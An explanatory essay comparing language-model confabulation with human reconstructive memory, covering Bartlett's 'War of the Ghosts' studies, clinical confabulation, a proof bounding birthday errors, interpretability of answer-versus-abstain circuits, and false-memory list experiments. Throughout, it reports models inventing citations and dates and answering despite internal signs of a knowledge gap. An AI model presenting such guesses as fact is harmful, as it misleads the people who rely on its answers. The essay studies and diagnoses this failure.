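# Plausible reconstruction and faithful report in language model confabulation

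## What separates a faithful report from a plausible reconstruction

Confabulation is stating something made up as fact, without intending to deceive. Doctors use the word when patients fill gaps in memory with events that never happened. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, which can give fluent, detailed answers to factual questions that are wrong. Psychologists have studied confabulation in people since the 1910s, and much of what they learned concerns how a person can fill a gap in memory without noticing the gap.

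A fabricated citation from academic publishing shows what a model's plausible reconstruction looks like. In December 2025, a journal that the education researcher Ben Williamson helps to edit received a manuscript citing a nonexistent article by him, "Education governance and datafication", in the *European Educational Research Journal* for 2021, volume 20, issue 3, pages 279 to 296. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, confirms that he has published in that journal and worked on every topic in the title. A quick search turned up the same title with a co-author and a different journal, year and page range. According to an analysis of this one reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, such citations recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords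 in predictable ways.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers build it in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the preceding text; *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) describes text generation in the same terms. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* is one half and about 4.6 if *p* is one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

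That penalty does not measure whether the text is true. The weights still come to encode facts, because a model that gives a high probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is" receives a smaller penalty. A model's parametric memory is what it can produce from its weights alone, and it does not hold facts as separate records. The weights that produce the capital of France also produce the general form of an academic reference: surname, initial, year, a title with the right sort of nouns, and a journal in the right field.

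Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers train it on example conversations and reward the kinds of answers that they or their raters prefer, or that score well on automatic checks.

When someone then asks a question, software adds it to the model's context, which is all the text the model can read while answering, including instructions, documents and earlier turns. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At low values it nearly always picks the most likely one, but at higher values its choices vary more, so the same question can get different answers. If the model has a search tool, the search results are also added to the context, and the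 model can use them in its answer.

"I don't know" is one of many possible continuations, and a model produces it only when it gives it enough probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of a model producing a false answer instead. When asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. The title was wrong, and the correct year was 2001. Two other popular models also got both wrong.

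### Bartlett and "The War of the Ghosts"

People fill gaps too. The best-known demonstration comes from the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who ran his early experiments in Cambridge between 1913 and 1916 and described them in his 1932 book *Remembering*. His most famous material was "The War of the Ghosts", a folk tale that the anthropologist Franz Boas had recorded from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet, a Native American language. In the story, two young men from Egulac go to the river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe invite them to join a raid. One man declines and the other goes. During the fight, the man who went hears that he is wounded, feels nothing, and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

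Bartlett picked the story because its order of events would puzzle educated English readers. Each participant read it twice at normal speed, wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later, and then wrote it out again after longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years (Wagoner, 2015, *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*).

The versions got shorter as readers dropped the excuse about having no arrows and garbled, then lost, the place names. Readers often made the details they kept more familiar. Hunting seals became fishing, and by the second attempt more than half had turned the canoes into boats. They also added things, mostly explanations. The "something black" became the dying man's breath or his soul. One reader first took the story to be supernatural, then decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and felt that everything made sense. Wagoner points out that such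 a reinterpretation often appeared first in a reader's comments on the task and only later replaced the original in the written story. By then the reader was remembering an inference as part of the story, which is a failure of source monitoring (working out where a remembered piece of information came from).

One retelling, written after 20 hours and reproduced in DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts*, mixes accurate recall with reconstruction. The men go fishing, one refuses to join the raid "on the ground of family ties", and somebody is injured. A cry goes up that the enemy are ghosts, though in the original the ghosts are the young man's own party. The retelling correctly includes the black thing and the death. Someone who had only this text could not tell that the death was remembered and the ghostly enemy was reconstructed, because the reader wrote both in the same style.

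Bartlett also passed the story along a chain of people, each of whom read the previous person's version. In one chain, the black thing "rushed" from the man's mouth, then "flew", then became his soul, and later his spirit, which left the world. The last version doesn't mention a spirit.

Bartlett argued from results like these that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction". A reader first forms a general impression of the story ("not English", say, or "a dream"). When recalling it later, the reader builds a version that justifies the impression, using a few striking details and a schema, Bartlett's word for an active organisation of past experience. He called people's underlying tendency to connect what is in front of them to something they already know "effort after meaning".

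Textbooks often turn Bartlett's findings into the claim that memory is always unreliable. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that his data never supported this claim, although he did make it in places. One woman recalled two of the story's proper names after ten years, which his theory could explain because it allowed vivid details to come back nearly intact. Bartlett also reported no statistics, and the memory researcher Henry Roediger objected in 1997 that the book contained no true experiment. Two years later, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger (1999) repeated the study with tests after 15 minutes, a week and six months. Their subjects forgot more as time passed, and distortions made up a growing share of what they did recall. So a moderate form of the central finding stands, in which people recall some things accurately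 and rebuild others, and the rebuilt share grows over time.

### Confabulation in patients

Bartlett's readers had healthy memories, but in patients with certain kinds of brain damage or dementia, reconstruction can dominate recall. StatPearls, a medical reference work, defines confabulation, also called "honest lying", as generating a false memory without intending to deceive. Doctors report it most often in Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder that results from thiamine deficiency, usually after years of heavy drinking. It also occurs in Alzheimer's disease and after head injuries.

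*Stranger than Fiction*, a 2017 article on everyday confabulation, describes a patient with frontal brain damage, whom it calls Henry. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months when the true figure is 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. He filled a gap with his first answer, then defended it with his second. He was sincere both times, and his answers were reasonable guesses given that he had no better information.

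Clinicians call such answers provoked confabulation because a question prompts them. StatPearls gives the example of a patient who, asked to name the forty-fourth US president, answers with the wrong name when "I don't know" would have been accurate. Spontaneous confabulation occurs without such a prompt. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, reports a florid case in a 61-year-old man whose false memories included where he was and the date. Specialists still disagree about the causes of confabulation and how to classify its types.

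A listener usually cannot tell a plausible reconstruction from a faithful report. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, most confabulations consist of habits and repeated events that the patient mistakes for one particular occasion, so they sound ordinary. A patient known as MG, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG's symptoms and sent him along. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. The patient's manner doesn't help either, because people who confabulate tend to feel strongly that they are right and to resist correction, as *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* notes.

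### Lies, honest errors and lucky guesses

A faithful report and a plausible reconstruction can use the same words. A faithful report conveys what the speaker has grounds for and shows which parts are remembered, read, inferred or guessed. A plausible reconstruction fills a gap with an answer built from general expectations, whether or not that answer turns out to be true.

To return to the year of Kalai's dissertation, three librarians could all wrongly answer 2002 for different reasons. The first knows it was 2001 and is lying. The second looks it up in a catalogue with a misprint and replies, "The catalogue gives 2002." The date is wrong, but this is an honest error and a faithful report, because the librarian passes on what they read and names the source. Only the third confabulates, by stating as fact a year that simply came to mind, without any record or memory of the date.

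The same distinction applies to models' errors. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) do not count it as confabulation when a model repeats a mistake from its training data. Such a model is misinformed, as the second librarian was.

Now suppose that a fourth librarian, also without any record, says "2001". The answer is correct, but it isn't a faithful report because it presents a guess as knowledge. "Probably around 2001, but I'm guessing" would have been faithful. Bartlett found a real instance of this problem in an experiment on perception. He showed people a picture for a fraction of a second, and 80% of them claimed to have read a warning to trespassers on a nearly illegible sign beside a gate. They may well have been right, but they were supplying what such signs usually say. Others did the same thing, with less luck, when they supplied "keep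 off the grass".

In the philosophy of memory, *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* challenges the standard definition of confabulation as *false* memory, because a confabulated memory can happen to be accurate. Similarly, when a language model is tested, a count of its correct answers includes lucky guesses as well as things it knew. A model that guesses well will look honest on the questions it happens to get right, but its wrong answers will come with no warning.

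### What a model can report on

A model can make statements about the world, the text in its context, and its own actions and reasons. The grounds for a statement depend on which of these it is about.

A model's grounds for a statement about the world, such as the year of a dissertation, are either parametric memory or something in the context, like a page that a search returned. A checker has to compare the answer with outside evidence.

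Statements about text in the context are easier to check because the text is available for comparison. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) gives the example of a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumps over a creek. A translation with a girl and a river contradicts the source. A translation with a "large creek" does not contradict it, but adds a detail missing from the source, much as Bartlett's readers did. The paper also describes a classification that separates conflict with the user's input, conflict with the model's own earlier output, and conflict with the facts. An answer can conflict with the user's input and still be true, as when a user asks for the most efficient truck and the model correctly names the most efficient car.

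That classification does not cover a model's account of what it did and why. People now give models long tasks that involve software tools, and they often rely on the model's closing summary to learn what happened. If the summary includes a claim that all the tests passed, they can check a log to see whether the model ran any. The model's reasons are harder to check because no log records why it chose one approach over another.

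Some questions about the world are also partly about the model. Berberette and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores, which are animals that feed on dead matter, and then to give a citation for its description. The model named and summarised a paper that does not exist. Its answer was false both as a claim about the literature and as an account of where the description came from.

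### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Most people call these errors hallucinations, but some doctors want to replace the term. In August 2023 the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton argued for "confabulation" in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reported. A few months later Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made a longer case in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* A hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. A language model has no sensory experiences, so it cannot mistake one for reality; in their words, "it is making things up." They admit that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid.

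Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the word is more considerate of people with mental illness and suits an activity that healthy people engage in too. They also favor it because they see confabulation as a valuable impulse to turn scattered information into a coherent story. To test this, they scored replies in three datasets from 0 to 1 for how story-like they were, and the invented replies averaged higher in all three. This is weaker evidence about models than it seems, because not all the replies came from models. In one dataset, where invented replies averaged 0.620 and truthful ones 0.518, people had written the originals. Another mixed human and model replies. In the third, where ChatGPT had produced all the invented replies, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.655 for invented replies and 0.638 for truthful ones.

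de Boer and colleagues, writing in June 2026, divide the vocabulary by type of system. They keep "hallucination" for speech recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turn sound into text and sometimes insert words that nobody spoke. For language models they prefer "confabulation".

One objection to both words is that they attribute too much mind to a model. Sui and colleagues call both anthropomorphizing analogies. Smith and colleagues reply that they do not want to humanise the technology, and they list it as an advantage of "confabulation" that it implies no consciousness. That last claim seems hasty. In the clinic the word describes a patient who believes what he says, and "without intent to deceive" would normally be said of someone who could have had that intent. Smith and colleagues humanise language models further when they compare them to a left brain hemisphere working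 without the right one.

De Boer and colleagues take the more careful position that the likeness is in observable behaviour, such as filling gaps and seeking coherence, while the mechanisms are fundamentally different. Used this way, "confabulation" describes output that states something specific as fact without any basis. Williamson could establish this about the 2021 article without taking a view on whether a language model believes things.

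## How a plausible answer arises without the fact behind it

When a model invents a journal article, it may never have learned about the real one, may have learned about it but failed to retrieve it, or may have picked up a false version from its training text. It may also have answered even though its internal activity already indicated that it lacked the information. The resulting sentence can look the same in all these cases, but the remedy depends on the cause. After Bartlett, psychologists knew that people mix memory with expectation, and they faced a similar problem in working out the proportions.

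### Weighing a memory against an expectation

Suppose someone saw an apple yesterday and now tries to recall how wide it was. Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), in *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, treat this as a problem of combining two pieces of evidence. One is the memory trace, which points to roughly the right size but with some noise. The other is the expectation, or what the person knows about the usual size of apples. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

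recalled size = *w* × trace + (1 − *w*) × expectation

*w* = expectation variance / (expectation variance + trace variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a vague memory has a large variance. (Hemmer and Steyvers use *w* for the weight on the expectation, which is 1 minus the *w* above.)

Suppose the trace indicates 9 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, while apples average 7 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Then *w* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the person recalls 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4 cm. If the trace's standard deviation were only 0.5 cm, *w* would be 0.8 and the answer would be 8.6 cm. With no trace, *w* would be zero and the person would answer 7 cm, the average for apples.

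Relying on expectations like this makes recall more accurate on average. In the example, the average squared error is 4 for someone who uses only the trace, 1 for someone who always answers 7 cm, and 0.8 for someone who combines them. But combining them biases recall of unusual apples toward the typical size, so the person will on average remember a 9 cm apple as 7.4 cm. A listener can't tell from the answer "7.4 cm" that four fifths of the weight was on expectation. To make it a faithful report, the speaker would have to add something like "I barely remember it, but apples are usually about that size."

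Hemmer and Steyvers tested the idea with pictures of fruit, vegetables and abstract blue shapes. Eighteen students first judged the smallest, average and largest size of each fruit and vegetable. Then 25 students saw pictures for two seconds each and later reproduced the sizes with a slider. They tended to overestimate small items and underestimate large ones. Their knowledge of each item's usual size also affected what they recalled. When two items were the same size on the screen, students recalled one that was small for its kind, such as a small apple, as larger than one that was big for its kind, such as a huge strawberry.

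The pull towards the average size was strongest for the shapes, although the students had no prior knowledge of them and the formula therefore predicts only a weak pull. When the true size of a shape went up by one unit, the recalled size went up by only about 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for fruit. Hemmer and Steyvers suggest that people store unfamiliar things less precisely, which increases the trace variance and lowers *w*. That is plausible, but they added this assumption to the model after seeing the data.

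### How replay could build expectations

The formula takes expectations as given. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) simulates how a brain might acquire them, using two networks. One stands for the hippocampus, a brain region that people need to form new memories of events. It memorises a scene after a single exposure and returns a stored scene when given part of it, or even random noise. The other stands for the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. It is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from the list.

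Spens and Burgess stored 10,000 simple images in the hippocampal network, fed it noise so that it replayed them, and trained the neocortical network to reproduce the replayed images. The neocortical network could then rebuild a whole image from a fragment. It encodes each scene as a short list of numbers, which can't hold every detail, so it learns what scenes of a given type have in common, such as the desks and chairs in offices. As recall comes to depend more on this network, memories drift towards what is typical. This fits the finding that the distorted share of what people recall grows over time.

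In a fuller version of the model, the hippocampus keeps details only where the neocortex predicts them badly. Someone who meets a strange animal in a forest would store the animal in detail but rely on expectation for most of the trees. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, reach a similar view by treating memory as a form of compression, which has to discard something. On their account, an experienced chess player should make fewer errors when recalling positions from real games, but more when the pieces are arranged at random.

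The neocortical network produces imagined scenes the same way it produces remembered ones, by decoding a list of numbers into a complete picture. Nothing in the picture marks which parts came from stored detail and which from general knowledge.

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) extends the idea to stories, using a language model, Mistral 7B, to simulate the neocortex. The simulated hippocampus stores a compressed gist of each story plus the passages that the gist predicts worst. To recall a story, the system looks up this material and adds it to the language model's context, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, and the model writes out a full version. Later training uses the rewritten stories in place of the originals, so each memory becomes an approximation of an approximation. The stories shift towards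 what the language model would predict, much as people's recollections shift towards what they expect.

Simulations like these show that this mechanism could produce the distortions seen in people, though the brain may work differently. Spens and Burgess compare memories of particular events to text in a language model's context, and general knowledge to the model's weights. By this comparison, a chatbot with no relevant document in its context is like the neocortical network working without a hippocampus. The comparison is imperfect because weights can also store particular sentences word for word. Whether they store a particular fact depends partly on how often it appeared in training.

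### Why pretraining leads to wrong birthdays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Birthdays are hard to infer because they follow no pattern. A model can infer that a computer science dissertation probably mentions algorithms, but a person's name and career give no clue to the day they were born. For arbitrary facts like this, the paper proves a lower limit on the errors of a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of birthday statements in the training text that concern a person whose birthday appears there exactly once.

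The proof starts by estimating how many people's birthdays are missing from the training text. If we remove one birthday statement at random, the remaining text lacks that person's birthday only if the statement was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If the text has 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are singletons, about 20% of new statements will be about people whose birthdays are not in the text.

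The next step is a hypothetical true-or-false test about birthdays. Half of its statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half give wrong dates picked at random. A simple rule accepts a date if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates, and rejects it otherwise. The birthdays of new people had no influence on the model's weights, so the rule does no better than chance on those people. If 20% of the people are new, the rule gets at least about 10% of the test wrong.

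The last step turns mistakes on the test into mistakes in what the model writes. There are two kinds to consider:

- The rule accepts a wrong date. Then the model gives that date a probability above 1/364 and will sometimes write it. The same date has only half that weight in the test, because wrong dates share half of the test between them. So the rate of written errors is at least twice the rate of test errors.
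- The rule rejects a true date. Then the model gives the true date too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the total probability that it gives to low-rated answers matches how often such answers occur in the source. The probability missing from the true date must therefore have gone to other low-rated answers, nearly all of them wrong. True statements also make up half of the test, so the factor of two appears here as well.

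Doubling the 10% gives back the singleton rate, minus some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training statements and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the 1/364 threshold. With 100 million statements, the two middle terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% would give wrong birthdays at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 statements, the term containing *N* is about 0.9 and the formula guarantees nothing.

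The errors in this formula are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. Singletons, the birthdays that appear once, only help to estimate how many such people there are. A model could therefore memorise every singleton and still satisfy the formula.

The proof assumes that each person's birthday is random and unrelated to anyone else's, that there is only one way to write it, that the training text contains no false statements, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. According to the paper, errors should be even more common when the text contains mistakes, when questions differ from the training text, or when facts can be worded in several ways. Real facts are often not random, though, and a model that has learned their patterns will guess right more often than the formula allows for.

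The formula also allows a model to avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to every question. Such a model would have a large δ, however, because the training text usually states a birthday when the subject comes up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could reduce its training penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. A well-trained base model therefore cannot avoid errors, but post-training can move it away from calibration in this sense and teach it to decline to answer. The paper argues that post-training does this too rarely because the usual tests reward guessing.

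### How a model commits to an answer

A chatbot has usually had some training in declining to answer, so a fabricated answer means that something inside it favoured answering. Researchers can look for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used this tool to find features that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing named in the question. These features influence whether the model answers, since changing their activity could make it refuse questions about people and things it did have facts about.

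In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. A question about which sport Michael Jordan plays activates the familiar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the "I can't answer" features stay active and the model declines. When researchers strengthened the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model named an arbitrary sport, sometimes chess.

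This mechanism can go wrong when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, and when researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. An invented article by a real specialist, like the one attributed to Williamson, could arise the same way, though nobody has traced that case. The account is incomplete. Raising the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the experiments needed changes far larger than the features' normal activity.

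In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used output scores to predict whether a model would answer or admit it didn't know. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an admission such as "Unsure". A positive difference predicted an answer, and the sign of the difference matched what the models did 97.6% of the time.

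The questions came from three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable items. Some unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with a passage that lacks the needed information. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models' internal activity carried information about which questions were unanswerable. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

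To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each of a model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward sublayers, which process the information at each position. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, pressure to close them. The few components whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the total, make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that favour abstaining tend to be in later layers than those that favour answering, and are often too weak to reverse the margin already built up.

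They then tested the circuit by changing it:

| Change to the circuit | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Moderately amplify the parts that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Moderately amplify the parts that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying either group therefore reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Much stronger amplification of the parts that favour answering almost eliminated wrongful refusals, but even a thousandfold amplification of the parts that favour abstaining did not stop the model from answering many unanswerable questions.

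Surprisingly, when Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that favour answering, 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. So besides favouring answering, these parts help the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

Nguyen and colleagues found better evidence that the circuit matters when they trained a small separate network to read the circuit's activity and predict whether a question was answerable. The network chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% when the choice was based on the sign of the models' own margin. A similar network that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit was correct only about 69% of the time. The models evidently contained usable information about unanswerable questions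 that their decisions did not reflect. But the study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the date of Kalai's birthday, and the work on familiar names is more relevant to those cases.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A detected gap concerns the model's decision to answer, so it can occur whether the model never learned the fact or failed to retrieve it, and a checker needs to test for it separately. The following procedure is for a checker who already knows the correct answer. It works best with search off and a fresh context, so that any correct answer has to come from the weights.

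1. Ask the question again in about ten different wordings, without adding hints. If the model gets it right more often than guessing would explain, it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it the first time.
2. If every rewording fails, find a passage that states the fact, cut it off just before the answer, and have the model continue it eight times. If most of the continuations are correct, the model learned the fact but did not retrieve it when asked.
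3. If that fails too, compare the wrong answers. When they differ from one attempt to the next, the model probably never learned the fact. When they agree, it may have learned a false version, and the checker should look for that version in the training data or on the web.
4. In every case, ask again and say that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. If the model now declines, but still answers similar questions that it gets right, it probably detected the gap the first time and answered anyway.

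The rewording test comes from *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026). They labelled errors using 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten paraphrases gave much the same labels. They call an error that some rewording fixes a "semantic illusion". The term refers to how people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. They reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that no rewording fixes, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

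Kim and colleagues count a single correct answer as proof that the model can reach the fact. That is risky when there are few possible answers, because the model could guess correctly. The two models they studied most closely answered the typical fixable question correctly on only 17% and 13% of its paraphrases. Someone who guesses a birth month at random ten times has a 58% chance of being right at least once, compared with under 3% for a full date. A checker should therefore require several correct answers for a month, but could give more weight to a single correct date.

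*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), the source of the unfinished-passage test, evaluated 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had learned 95 to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, they failed to consistently answer questions on roughly a quarter to a third of them.

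Rare facts were especially hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had learned 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but of the facts it had learned, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The direction of the question also mattered. A model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club), but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Most of this difficulty disappeared with multiple-choice answers, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but could not always produce it.

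These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models fabricate mainly because they lack facts. They are still consistent with the birthday proof, because Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, whereas many birthdays appear only in an obituary or nowhere. For smaller models, missing facts were still the main problem. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to learn 85% of the Wikipedia facts, compared with 23% for the largest.

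Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones, whereas Kim and colleagues could fix some errors by rewording. Both findings can be true because a new wording may fix one answer and spoil another, leaving the average unchanged. Some of the repaired answers may also be lucky samples, which is another reason to count how often the model gets the answer right.

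Comparing wrong answers is the least certain part of the procedure. A model can give the same wrong answer every time because it learned a false claim or because one guess is much more typical than the others. At a low temperature, even a weak preference can produce the same guess on every run. A matching false statement in the training data is much better evidence that the model learned a false claim. If the checker finds one, the model was misinformed and did not confabulate in the strict sense.

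Inviting the model to say "I don't know" can also mislead, since some models decline more often simply because the prompt mentions that option. The checker therefore needs to include questions the model can answer. With an open-weight model, the checker can also compute Nguyen and colleagues' margin to see how close the model came to declining.

The procedure gives a partial answer for Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it never learned the fact. It answered each time even though the prompt said to answer only if it knew, so its behaviour gives no sign that it detected that it didn't know. But three attempts are few, and its internal activity might have shown such a sign.

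The remedy for a wrong answer usually depends on its cause. If the model never learned the fact, it needs a source in its context, or else it should decline to answer. If it learned a false version, it needs a reliable source or retraining. If it detected that it lacked the fact but answered anyway, the way it decides whether to answer needs to change. If it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it, reasoning before answering often helps. Calderon and colleagues found that this recovered 40 to 65% of such facts in models built for reasoning, but at most 20% of the facts that the models had not learned. Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods for detecting or reducing errors and likewise found that the corrective ones worked far better on errors that rewording could fix. They also surveyed 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and that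 most of those had never tested whether a different wording or setting would have been enough.

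## Whether language models make the errors of human memory

Many of the methods psychologists developed for improving testimony are meant to counter particular weaknesses of human memory. Such a method is worth trying on a language model only if the model has that weakness. Researchers have therefore given models some of the classic memory experiments, including one that reliably makes people remember a word they never saw.

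### Remembering a word that was not on the list

In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, people study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream". Every word is associated with one that the list leaves out, here "sleep", which psychologists call the critical lure. When people are later asked which words they studied, many include the lure. James Deese used lists like this in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott developed the task in 1995.

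One explanation is that the listed words bring "sleep" to mind, and people then mistake the thought for a memory of seeing the word, which would be a failure of source monitoring. Another is that people remember the gist of a list better than its exact words, and "sleep" fits the gist. On either account, the false memory is a plausible reconstruction, because "sleep" is the sort of word such a list would contain.

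Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tried the task on text embeddings. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The researchers took 24 published lists, each with 15 words and a lure, and counted a word as "recognised" if its direction was close enough to those of the studied words. They set the threshold so that no unrelated word passed. The lure passed on 14 of the 24 lists, a rate of 0.583, compared with about 0.55 in people.

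The same group explained the result with a short proof in *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the numbers for "sleep" are a weighted average of the numbers for the studied words. With a simple similarity score, the score for "sleep" is the same weighted average of the studied words' scores. An average can't be lower than the lowest score in it, so any threshold that accepts every studied word also accepts "sleep". If "sleep" is close to such an average, the result still holds as long as the studied words pass by a wide enough margin.

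The proof is good evidence that this kind of memory will confuse related words. The close match with the human rate is less convincing. A different result on one list would change the embedding rate by about four percentage points, more than the gap between the embedding rate of 0.583 and the human rate of 0.55. When Barman and colleagues tried a second embedding model, the rate was only 0.208. The human rate varies too, and in another study people accepted 70% of the lures.

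### Models that can reread the list

Chatbots do much better when the list is in their context. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (since retitled *Strong Memory, Weak Control*), using the lists on which people accepted 70% of lures. The first message contained 12 lists, and each of the next 168 messages asked whether a word had been on any of them. The models had to answer without reasoning first, because the human version discourages careful deliberation.

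| Model | Lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Only Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B clearly made the human error. Qwen2 7B accepted lures no more often than other words it hadn't seen, so it was simply inaccurate. The three larger models almost never made the mistake and did not get worse as the conversation went on.

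Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, used the task as one of seven memory experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 studied 120 words from eight lists and later recognised all of them, but it also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. They describe this as consistent with the human effect, but the difference is only about six percentage points, and the two smaller models tested rejected every lure. Solving arithmetic problems between studying and answering made no difference to GPT-4.1's recognition of the studied words, probably because they were still in its context.

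The results differ mainly because a language model with the list in its context can check whether the word "sleep" occurs there. A fair human comparison would let people keep the list on the desk. Embeddings discard some of the original information, so a direction near "bed", "rest" and "tired" doesn't determine which words produced it. Barman and colleagues make a similar point about people, who have to check a doubtful memory against the same imperfect memory that produced it. On the 24 lists on which the embeddings had failed, a language model with 7 billion weights accepted no lures.

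A model's weights are lossy too, so false memories of this kind might appear when a model answers from parametric memory. None of these experiments tested that. Barman and colleagues report a rate of zero for "parametric memory", but the prompt in that test included the list. Training a model on the lists and then questioning it without them would match the human task more closely.

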